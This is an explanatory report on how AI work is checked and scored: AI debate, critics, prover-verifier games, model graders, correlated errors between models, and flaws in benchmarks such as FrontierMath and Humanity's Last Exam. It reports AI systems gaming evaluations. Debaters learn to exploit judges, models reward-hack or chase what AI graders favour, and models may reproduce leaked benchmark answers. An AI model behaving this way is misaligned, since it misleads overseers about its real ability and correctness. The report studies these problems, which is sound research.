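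Of the 92 human judges, 38 (41.3 percent) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6 percent) were right after it. In a comparison where the judge questioned a single model that argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate therefore probably corrected some false beliefs. But the judges chose between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time, and 92 people who guessed would get at least 53 right about once in 11 tries.

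A weighted vote among several human judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Debate had mixed effects on model judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall may be due to chance. An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), tested human and model judges on claims about COVID-19. After a debate, models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5 percent of claims correctly, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges. It is too early to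 say whether people or models are better judges in general.

The main danger is that debaters learn to persuade the judge whether or not their claims are true, which researchers call judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, one team raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning this year by training models through debate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another team found that training through debate led to less reward hacking than a more ordinary kind of AI feedback. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

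Some influences on the judge have nothing to do with the evidence. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that when debaters took turns, whoever spoke second had a significant advantage. Carro's team avoided this by having both debaters write at the same time. In the 2025 experiments, models also preferred to defend the side that suited the judge's described character, even when they had favoured the other side beforehand. That would be a serious problem if both debaters could choose their sides, because the judge might never hear the case against a popular mistake.

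### Is one critic enough?

A full debate may be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a computer could mark, so they knew when the judge was wrong. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its own answer with no critic.

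The critic helped in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than in the baseline and rejected right ones about as often. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two. Letting the proposer and critic reply to each other did not help either, and the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit.

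Elasky and colleagues found that success required a critic that was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and a judge that checked the critic's objection. In the two pairings that failed, the judge did much less of its own checking once a critic had commented, and treated the objection as an opinion to report.

A critic can refute the false claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime by replying "try *n* = 40". This reply is a certificate, because the judge can calculate that 40² + 40 + 41 = 41² without trusting the critic. If the critic just said that the claim looks doubtful, the judge would have only an opinion.

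Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, especially since the three that worked included the most capable models. All the problems also had answers that a program can check. For a question such as whether an experiment is well designed, a critic may have no counterexample to offer, and the judge would again have to weigh opinions.

### Teaching a solver to write checkable answers

Researchers can also train the solver to give explanations that a weaker model can follow. In a prover–verifier game, a prover model writes solutions and a smaller verifier model learns to tell right from wrong. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 for yes-or-no questions, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues published a version for school mathematics in 2024. In the 2024 version, the prover sometimes plays a helpful role, earning a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier,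 and sometimes a sneaky role, earning a reward for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the game repeats.

Suppose the claim is that *n*² − *n* is even for every whole number *n*. A strong solver might write only that this is obvious, and a weak verifier would have to accept the claim on trust. A more helpful solver would write that *n*² − *n* equals *n*(*n* − 1), that one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, and that an even number times any whole number is even. The verifier can check each step even if it could not have found the argument itself.

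The main drawback of training a model to be both correct and easy to check is that it solves fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. Researchers call this the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses two models instead of one. The solver is trained only to be correct, and the translator rewrites its solution in a form that the verifier can check. In the experiments, training was stable and there was no legibility tax.

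Using a translator creates a new risk that it may write a convincing argument for something the solver didn't find, or quietly repair a faulty step. The paper proves that if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the translator will be faithful to the solver and easy to check. Real training may not reach that equilibrium. A translator would still have been useful to Dana Moshkovitz, who needed AI help to read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. That proof has a Lean version, so a mistake in the translation could mislead a reader about why the conjecture is true, but not about whether it is true.

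### Can a model grade what people struggle to grade?

The simplest way to use AI as a checker is to have a model score an answer. Companies do this on a large scale in training, so the model being trained can learn behaviour that a flawed grader rewards. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one commentator's impression, but graders do have measurable biases. Elasky and colleagues recount a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong models acting as judges can favour an answer because of where it appears, because it is long or because they wrote it themselves.

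In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge the quality of proposals for AI safety research, which no program can mark. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

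In 60 percent of cases, the best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the researcher who set the label. The estimate for people is 77 percent, based on the scores of other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher.

Fable's score of 60 percent is only slightly better than guessing. A model that guessed at random on each of the 92 pairs would score about that well or better once in 26 tries. The test covered 19 models, and if all of them had guessed, the best would have reached 60 percent about half the time. Some evidence suggests that Fable did more than guess. Its score rose from 48 percent at the lowest reasoning effort to 60 percent at the highest, and it rose by the same amount in a harder version of the test.

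Fable's errors also followed a pattern. It was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60 percent, so it must have got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, which is much worse than guessing. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave by up to 25 points.

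Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better, scoring near chance even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41 percent. With only 92 pairs, a score that low could be bad luck, but it could also come from a bias like Fable's.

The figure for people is also open to doubt. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. Agreement among those who felt strongly confident reached 68 percent after discussion, and agreement on the 92 pairs chosen for their large differences in score reached 77 percent. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* objected that the people could discuss their judgments while the models could not. One of the researchers agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgments.

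The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and nobody carried out the projects to see which would succeed. A model that disagreed with the label might therefore occasionally have been right. The test shows that models can't yet stand in for these researchers' opinions, but it doesn't show how good those opinions are.

Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, each with a score to improve. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The human attempts came from 24 experts, at least two for each problem.

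The two tests differ in what they measure as well as in how easy they are to mark. TasteVal measures how well a model investigates a given problem, and *TASTE* measures how well it chooses between proposals without trying either. A model in TasteVal finds out after each experiment whether its idea worked, while a safety researcher comparing two plans for dealing with future AI systems gets no such feedback. People who hope to use AI to check safety research therefore can't assume that a model that does well on TasteVal will also do well at checking that research.

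### Do the solver and the checker make the same mistakes?

Models learn from much of the same text through similar training methods, so a checker may miss exactly the mistakes that a solver makes. Suppose each of two models accepts 20 percent of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same wrong answer only 4 percent of the time. Otherwise, that share is 4 percent plus 16 percent times the correlation between their mistakes, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always err together. A correlation of 0.25 doubles the share to 8 percent. A correlation of 0.77 raises it to about 16 percent, so the second model catches only about a fifth of the wrong answers that the first accepts.

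*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared how 15 open models from five families judged the same claims, and found a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. Two models both accepted a false claim 13.3 percent of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

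The forecasting result probably overstates the danger of shared errors in checking proofs. When an event with a 20 percent chance happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it too low a probability, so they all err in the same direction even if they share no misconception. A proof, by contrast, is already right or wrong before anyone judges it. The study also used old models, with GPT-4o as the OpenAI model.

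*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more shared errors among models from the same developer, which supports using a checker from another company. But it also found more shared errors among accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and warns that building models on a different architecture may not be enough to reverse it. The most capable checker available is therefore likely to make mistakes similar to the solver's, and a less capable one makes more mistakes of its own.

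Using different models helped in one of Carro's experiments. When a panel of similar models discussed a question, members who started in the minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than those who started in the minority with the wrong answer corrected theirs. On panels of different models, the pattern reversed. But no way of combining model judges significantly improved the group's accuracy.

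More accurate checkers can make fewer shared mistakes even when they are no more independent. The study of 15 models also tested probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Probes cut the share of false claims that both checkers accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 percent, although their errors were slightly more correlated than those in the written answers.

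Tools make a bigger difference where the problem allows them. A solver and a checker may both give 8,051 as the product of 83 and 93, but a calculator gives 7,719. When Saarinen tested the claimed attack on HAWK, AI models built the program, but the evidence against the attack came from running it. Tools don't protect against a shared misreading of the question, though. If both models wrongly count 1 as a valid factor, they may write a test that accepts 1 × 8,051, and running the test won't reveal the mistake.

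Human spot checks cover that gap if people can judge the answers they sample. Suppose a model has approved 1,000 answers, and a person checks 50 of them at random and finds no mistakes. If 6 percent of the approved answers were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no mistakes less than 5 percent of the time, so the true error rate is probably lower. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the person would have to check about 300 answers and find no mistakes. Checking 300 short calculations would take an afternoon, but checking 300 long proofs with two referees each, as in First Proof, would take 600 referee reports.

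It takes less work to test an AI checker with planted mistakes. An expert can take 50 proofs known to be correct, change a sign or remove a necessary condition in each, and count how many of the errors the model catches. This measures the checker directly and needs no new refereeing. However, planted mistakes may be easier to see than ones that a capable solver made and failed to notice, so a good score may overstate how well the checker will do on real errors.

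## How are test problems marked when few people can solve them?

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. If 20 models each try 300 research problems, that makes 6,000 answers, far more than expert referees could read. Benchmark designers therefore look for problems that a program can mark, even if hardly anyone can solve them.

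Problem setters can choose the answer first and build the problem around it, as RSA Laboratories did with its challenge numbers. In capture-the-flag contests for security specialists, the organisers hide a short phrase, the flag, behind a cipher or program with a deliberate weakness, and contestants score by submitting the phrase. The marking program only has to compare each submission with the flag. Puzzle hunts usually work this way too, with a hidden word or phrase as the answer.

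Most research mathematics has no hidden phrase, so designers ask for a number that is hard to guess. For example, if every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same place inside, then one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Five points would make a poor test question, because a solver who assumes that the number always doubles also gets 16. Six points give 31 regions, not 32, and 100 points give 3,926,176, which nobody is likely to guess.

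A program can sometimes check an answer without an answer key. If the task is to find four different positive whole numbers with *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ + *d*³, and a solver submits 1, 12, 9 and 10, the program calculates 1,729 on both sides and accepts. Designers can therefore set problems that nobody has solved. *About FrontierMath*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the group's collection of such problems and explains that a program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. From very rough guesses about each problem, the group estimates that at least 10 percent and probably less than 40 percent have no solution that the program could accept, so nobody knows what a perfect score would be. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve a problem in the collection.

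### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI's main mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, does have an answer key. When the benchmark came out in November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explained in *FrontierMath* that over 60 mathematicians had helped develop its unpublished problems. Other experts reviewed each problem for mistakes, ambiguity and shortcuts. A solver who skipped the mathematics was supposed to have less than a 1 percent chance of guessing the answer. The best models at the time solved under 2 percent of the problems.

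In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, to FrontierMath. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each author spent several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into one problem that a program could mark.

A model can run Python programs while it works, and it submits its answer as a short program that usually returns a whole number or a formula. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one, so an unsure model loses nothing by guessing. By contrast, the October round of First Proof (2026) gave negative marks for wrong answers.

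The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 percent at its launch. By September 2026, 量子位 reported 83.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is OpenAI's own, and the company's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98. Tier 4 now has 41 unpublished problems, so 97.6 percent is 40 of them. Astra solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, so each problem has now been solved by at least one AI.

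### Naskręcki's problem

Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician in Poznań, Poland, wrote one of the Tier 4 problems. It asks for a single large whole number, and NDTV's *"Deeply Impressed": Polish Researcher Stunned After AI Cracks 20-Year Math Problem* reports that the reasoning behind it takes up 13 pages. No model had solved it before March 2026, when Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Tier 4 ten more times after its first test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that one of those extra runs got the right number.

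In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki analysed eleven runs. Each began from scratch with no memory of the others, so the model did not learn from its failures. He labels the successful run "Final", but it could equally have come first.

Of the ten wrong runs, two answered zero, five submitted programs that did not give the right number, and three estimated the answer from smaller cases. The three estimates were all 6.4 to 6.8 percent too high, close enough to one another that someone without the answer key might have taken them as confirming each other. The marking program rejected them because it required the exact number.

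In the successful run, the model also submitted a program but could not run it at the required size during the session. Its answer was labelled "our best guess" and was confirmed only by checking it against the key. That check could not establish whether the reasoning was good, and the best evidence on that is Naskręcki's own opinion. In a post that NDTV quotes, he called the solution "very nice, clean" and "almost human".

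His report also scores each run from 0 to 7 for how many steps of the official solution it found. The successful run got 7, and the next best got 4.5. Naskręcki produced the report with the AI tool Claude Code, and some of the averages are wrong. For example, it gives a mean of 0.5 for the two runs that answered zero, although it lists their scores as 0.5 and 2.5. The step scores therefore need some caution, but they don't affect the count of one correct answer in eleven.

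### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A solver can reach a correct answer that is hard to guess even if the argument has a gap. In the circle puzzle, the number of regions is a fourth-degree polynomial in the number of points, and only one such polynomial gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for the first five cases. A solver can count those cases, assume without justification that the formula has this form, and calculate 3,926,176 for 100 points. The answer earns full marks, though a referee would reject the same work as a proof.

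When Tier 4 was new, models had solved only three of its problems, and 量子位 reports that those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved a different problem using a more legitimate shortcut. It apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. This was within the rules, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that models may look up mathematics papers. Finding such a preprint would be useful to a mathematician, but solving the problem this way is weak evidence that the model could have done the skipped work itself.

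Scores for final answers can be a poor guide to how well a model writes proofs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* made this argument about o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. It scored 32 percent on FrontierMath with a Python tool but was "nowhere close" to excelling at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. Models have since become far better at proofs, but FrontierMath's first four tiers still don't require them.

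Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems by Paul Erdős. Models must submit each proof or disproof in Lean, and Comparator, the program for judging Lean proofs, marks it. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

Most of the gap between 3 percent here and 97.6 percent on Tier 4 probably exists because nobody had solved any of these 68 problems beforehand. But the marking also matters. A model gets no credit if it finds a correct argument but reaches its spending limit while translating it into Lean, so this benchmark can understate mathematical ability, whereas Tier 4 can overstate it. The marking also depends on the 68 problem statements being correct. AI wrote 18 of them in Lean, and Epoch AI was still looking for more experts to review those.

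### What happens when the key is wrong?

A marking program can mark correct answers wrong if its answer key contains errors. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had experts review a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second time and found that about one in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to 量子位, OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them.

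The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI had fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. In Tier 4, it fixed 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, two of which are public.

Mistakes can be in the question or the marking program as well as in the official answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January the group found a faulty marking program for one Tier 4 problem and a faulty question in another. It also found that a public problem from the lower tiers was misstated. Several models had been marked wrong for answering 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as written.

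Agreement like this is a good way to find wrong answer keys. Models that make unrelated mistakes will almost never arrive at the same 12-digit number, so models that agree on one are either right or share a misunderstanding. The three estimates for Naskręcki's problem were much weaker evidence because they were close to each other but not equal.

The corrected Tier 4 key is more trustworthy for the same reason. At least one model has matched every answer in it, and if an author and a model separately derive the same large number, it is unlikely to be wrong. The derivations may not always be separate, though, because models helped find the errors and some corrections may have started as a model's answer.

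### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit in which researchers at FutureHouse used one of their own AI research agents and independent experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. Published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent. For the other 20 percent or so, the right answer depended on how one read the question.

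Published papers can also be wrong. The audit covered only two subjects, so 30 percent is not an error rate for the whole exam. The exam's organisers later checked a health-focused set of questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. A verified and revised version of the exam has since appeared.

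Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its answer fully. Ríos also blames the organisers' decision to keep only questions that leading models got wrong, which selects for hard questions but also for those with wrong answers in the key. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers in the key. If models solve 90 percent of the 950 sound questions, the organisers keep only 95 of them. But a model that answers one of the other 50 correctly is marked wrong, so nearly all 50 stay. The share of bad questions rises from 5 percent to about 34 percent.

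Later reviewers can remove such questions if they have time to work through them. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, says human experts received 13,000 questions and cut them to 3,000 for the first public version.

### Can a score be too high?

If 30 percent of an answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 70 percent. A model that scores 85 percent must have matched at least half of the key's wrong answers, which knowledge of the subject can't explain. It may have seen the key, or learned the same mistake from the same textbook as the person who wrote the question. On a multiple-choice test, it may also have matched some of them by chance.

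The audit could also be mistaken. If only 18 percent of the key is wrong, a model could score 85 percent by matching all of the correct answers and just one in six of the wrong ones. So someone should look at the particular questions behind a high score before accusing anyone of cheating.

Wrong answer keys can also make models look worse than they are. Before the FrontierMath audit, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times to see how many problems it could solve at least once, and argued that less than 70 percent of the benchmark was within reach of models at the time. About a third of the problems had fatal errors, so some of that apparent limit may have come from the answer key.

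A wrong answer in a key can help to catch copying, as mapmakers have done by adding streets that don't exist. The official number for Epoch AI's misstated public problem was wrong for the question as written, so a model that returned it would either have seen that number or have worked out what the author meant to ask.

### Leaked answers

A test is contaminated when its problems or solutions appear in a model's training data. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe the extreme case as a model that reproduces a solution instead of deriving it. A model that has memorized half the answers and can solve 40 percent of the remaining problems would score 70 percent on the test, but only 40 percent on new problems of the same difficulty.

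Leaked answers are a particular worry for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for its development and has access to many of the problems. On the old Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. If GPT-5.4 Pro had learned the answers, it should have done better on the 28, but it solved 25 percent of those and 55 percent of the 20. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all the problems but only some of the solutions. The model solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The comparison is good evidence against a massive leak, but it could easily miss a small one because there are so few problems and some of the answer keys are faulty.

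Cryptography benchmarks have the same weakness, because contestants often publish their solutions after a capture-the-flag contest. A model earns the same point for a flag it memorized from one of those solutions as for one it recovered by breaking the cipher.

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others on cryptography, using three kinds of marking. Each model had three attempts at each contest challenge.

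| Part of AICrypto | How answers were marked | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 multiple-choice questions | Program compares the choice with a key | 97.8% | 94.1% (best expert) |
| 150 contest challenges | Program checks the flag | 55.3% | 81.2% (average on 100 challenges) |
| 18 proofs | Experts grade by hand | 84.5% | 88.1% |

These models are now more than a year old, so the scores are useful mainly as a record of how they performed in 2025. To reduce the chance that the models had seen the problems in training, the researchers rewrote the multiple-choice questions, changed numbers in them, and used proofs from university exams that had never been online. They also took 137 of the 150 challenges from contests held in 2023 or later, but this is a weaker precaution because a model released in 2025 could have been trained on solutions from 2023.

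A more recent article on a company blog, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Public reports often describe historical flaws in detail, so Astra may have remembered some of them. The new flaws may also be harder, so the 61-point drop may not be due to memory alone. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give both sets of flaws to human specialists who had seen neither and compare how hard they found each set.

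## When is a sudden jump real, and when does the measurement make it?

The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from about 5 percent to 97.6 percent in 14 months. A score can rise that fast even if models improve steadily, because many hard problems take a lot of steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right.

Suppose a solution needs 50 steps, a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a correct solution is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If reliability per step rises to 99 percent, that chance rises to about 61 percent. Someone who saw only the finished solutions might think the model had suddenly learned to solve the problem, when its error rate per step had only fallen from 5 percent to 1 percent.

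The table shows six imaginary models, each of which makes half as many mistakes as the one before.

| Steps wrong | 50-step solutions fully right | Steps the model can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 5% | 8% | 14 |
| 2.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 1.25% | 53% | 55 |
| 0.625% | 73% | 111 |

The middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply. The last column roughly doubles each time, and comes from a formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the model completes half of the tasks that are ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps long. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the same relationship to explain how the length of tasks models can complete may grow exponentially while their error rate slowly approaches zero. All three columns describe the same improvement, so a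 writer can make it look slow, sudden or exponential by choosing which column to report.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions by giving models a list of words paired with numbers and asking them to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they tested without written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first word, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, these models made more new mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

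Self-correction can produce a real jump. If a model gets 5 percent of steps wrong but learns to find and fix four out of five of its mistakes, only 1 percent of steps stay wrong, and its success rate on 50-step problems rises from 8 to 61 percent. The model has gained a new ability, even though its first try at each step is no better than before.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until training used about 2 × 10²² operations, and then the score jumped. Wei's team concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

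In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring caused most of these jumps. On a sum with a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right 40 percent of the time gets the whole answer right only 1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per digit, it gets the whole answer right 33 percent of the time, although the average number of correct digits has only doubled, from two to four.

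Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers by how much of each one was wrong, and the jump became a steady rise. They also generated more test questions, which showed that the smaller models sometimes got the whole answer right. A short test can easily miss this, because a model that is right 1 percent of the time will score zero on about 60 percent of 50-question tests.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple choice is all-or-nothing because only the model's top answer counts. If the model's probability for the right option rises from 30 to 34 percent while its probability for the most probable wrong option falls from 35 to 33 percent, its score on that question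 goes from 0 to 1.

Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact-match scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", but they considered this an incomplete explanation.

A later case supports the sceptics. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a test on which 19 models scored near zero until training reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, after which scores surged. A trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' results on every step except the last. In one part of the test, that last step was a simple division, so the likelier explanation is that the weaker models' earlier mistakes had accumulated by then.

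### Jumps that survive a change of score

Some jumps remain even when researchers give partial credit. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of 12 tests, results improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and school mathematics problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

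For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that each model gave to the right answer. This score has no cut-off, but the threshold still appeared. Past the threshold, results rose gradually rather than jumping.

Luck can also produce a jump, because training starts from random numbers and two runs that differ only in those numbers can turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starts, then tested them on longer numbers than any they had trained on. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned to add longer numbers and another that mostly failed. The split remained when the score had no cut-off. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size.

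Developers rarely train a large model many times, so the public usually sees one result at each size. Suppose 30 percent of training runs would succeed at one size and 60 percent at the next. With one run at each size, there is a 42 percent chance that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds. This would look like a new ability, even though the probability of success had only doubled.

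The best evidence of a real change comes from inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that altering a few attention heads, the parts that control which earlier words a model draws on, brought out an ability before it would have appeared in training. Such abilities appeared suddenly and at random times while the overall loss fell smoothly. Both can happen at once because a model that learns thousands of small skills suddenly, each at a different time, will improve smoothly on average.

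Two reviews, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), conclude that the choice of score explains some jumps but not all. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth progress on only 18 of 46 tasks. Because the choice of score can produce a jump, a report of one should also give a partial-credit score for the same answers, where such a score exists.

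### More attempts

A problem can also go from unsolved to solved because someone tried more times. If a model has a 1-in-11 chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in eleven tries.

GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem in one of eleven runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 40 percent. The ten failed runs completed an average of 2.2 of the seven steps in the official solution, so the model was closer to solving the problem than a score of zero for each failure would indicate.

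Extra attempts help much more on some problems than on others. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős with one attempt at each, and Adamczewski and Bloom report that further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised the total to five. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved each of two others in only one of three attempts. On 56 of the remaining problems, it made 172 attempts and solved none. If each attempt had the benchmark's average 3 percent chance of success, 172 attempts would have been expected to produce about five solutions. An average success rate therefore can't show how much more attempts would help on a particular problem.

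More attempts also help only if there is a way to recognise the right answer. Lean can reject a thousand bad proofs without anyone reading them, but a person with eleven answers to Naskręcki's problem and no answer key would not know which to believe.

A report should include the number of attempts, how many succeeded, how people picked out the right one, and whether one model made all the attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined more than 100 runs by various models, which together solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57 percent. A single run of any one model could score much lower.

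### More computing, better tools and human help

Spending limits can turn a small difference in cost into a difference in score. The Erdős benchmark allowed $300 per problem. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used another model's prices and accidentally let Astra spend almost twice as much. In that run, Astra solved a third problem for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it was over the limit. Astra would have scored three instead of two in the same run if the limit had been $500.

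The cost of a solution should include failed attempts. Astra's cheapest solution cost $47, but all attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. A reader needs to know both the limit per attempt and the total.

Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, time and attempts used to draw an ability out of a model, can make just as large a difference. Zhao and colleagues retrained copies of a small model on a mixture of news and exam questions. Some copies scored close to zero on a four-option exam, where guessing would give 25 percent, because they had not learned to answer in the required format. A jump from 0 to 25 percent on such a test may therefore mean only that a model has learned to reply with a letter.

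The first AI solution to a FrontierMath open problem shows why testers should try other models on the same problem. Epoch AI reports that the problem was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved it first. Epoch AI then finished building a standard set of tools for such tests, and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 used them to solve it too. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like a breakthrough by one model.

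More tools do not always help. In an earlier test on other open conjectures, neither access to a library of mathematics papers nor the ability to delegate work to other agents improved results over a basic set-up.

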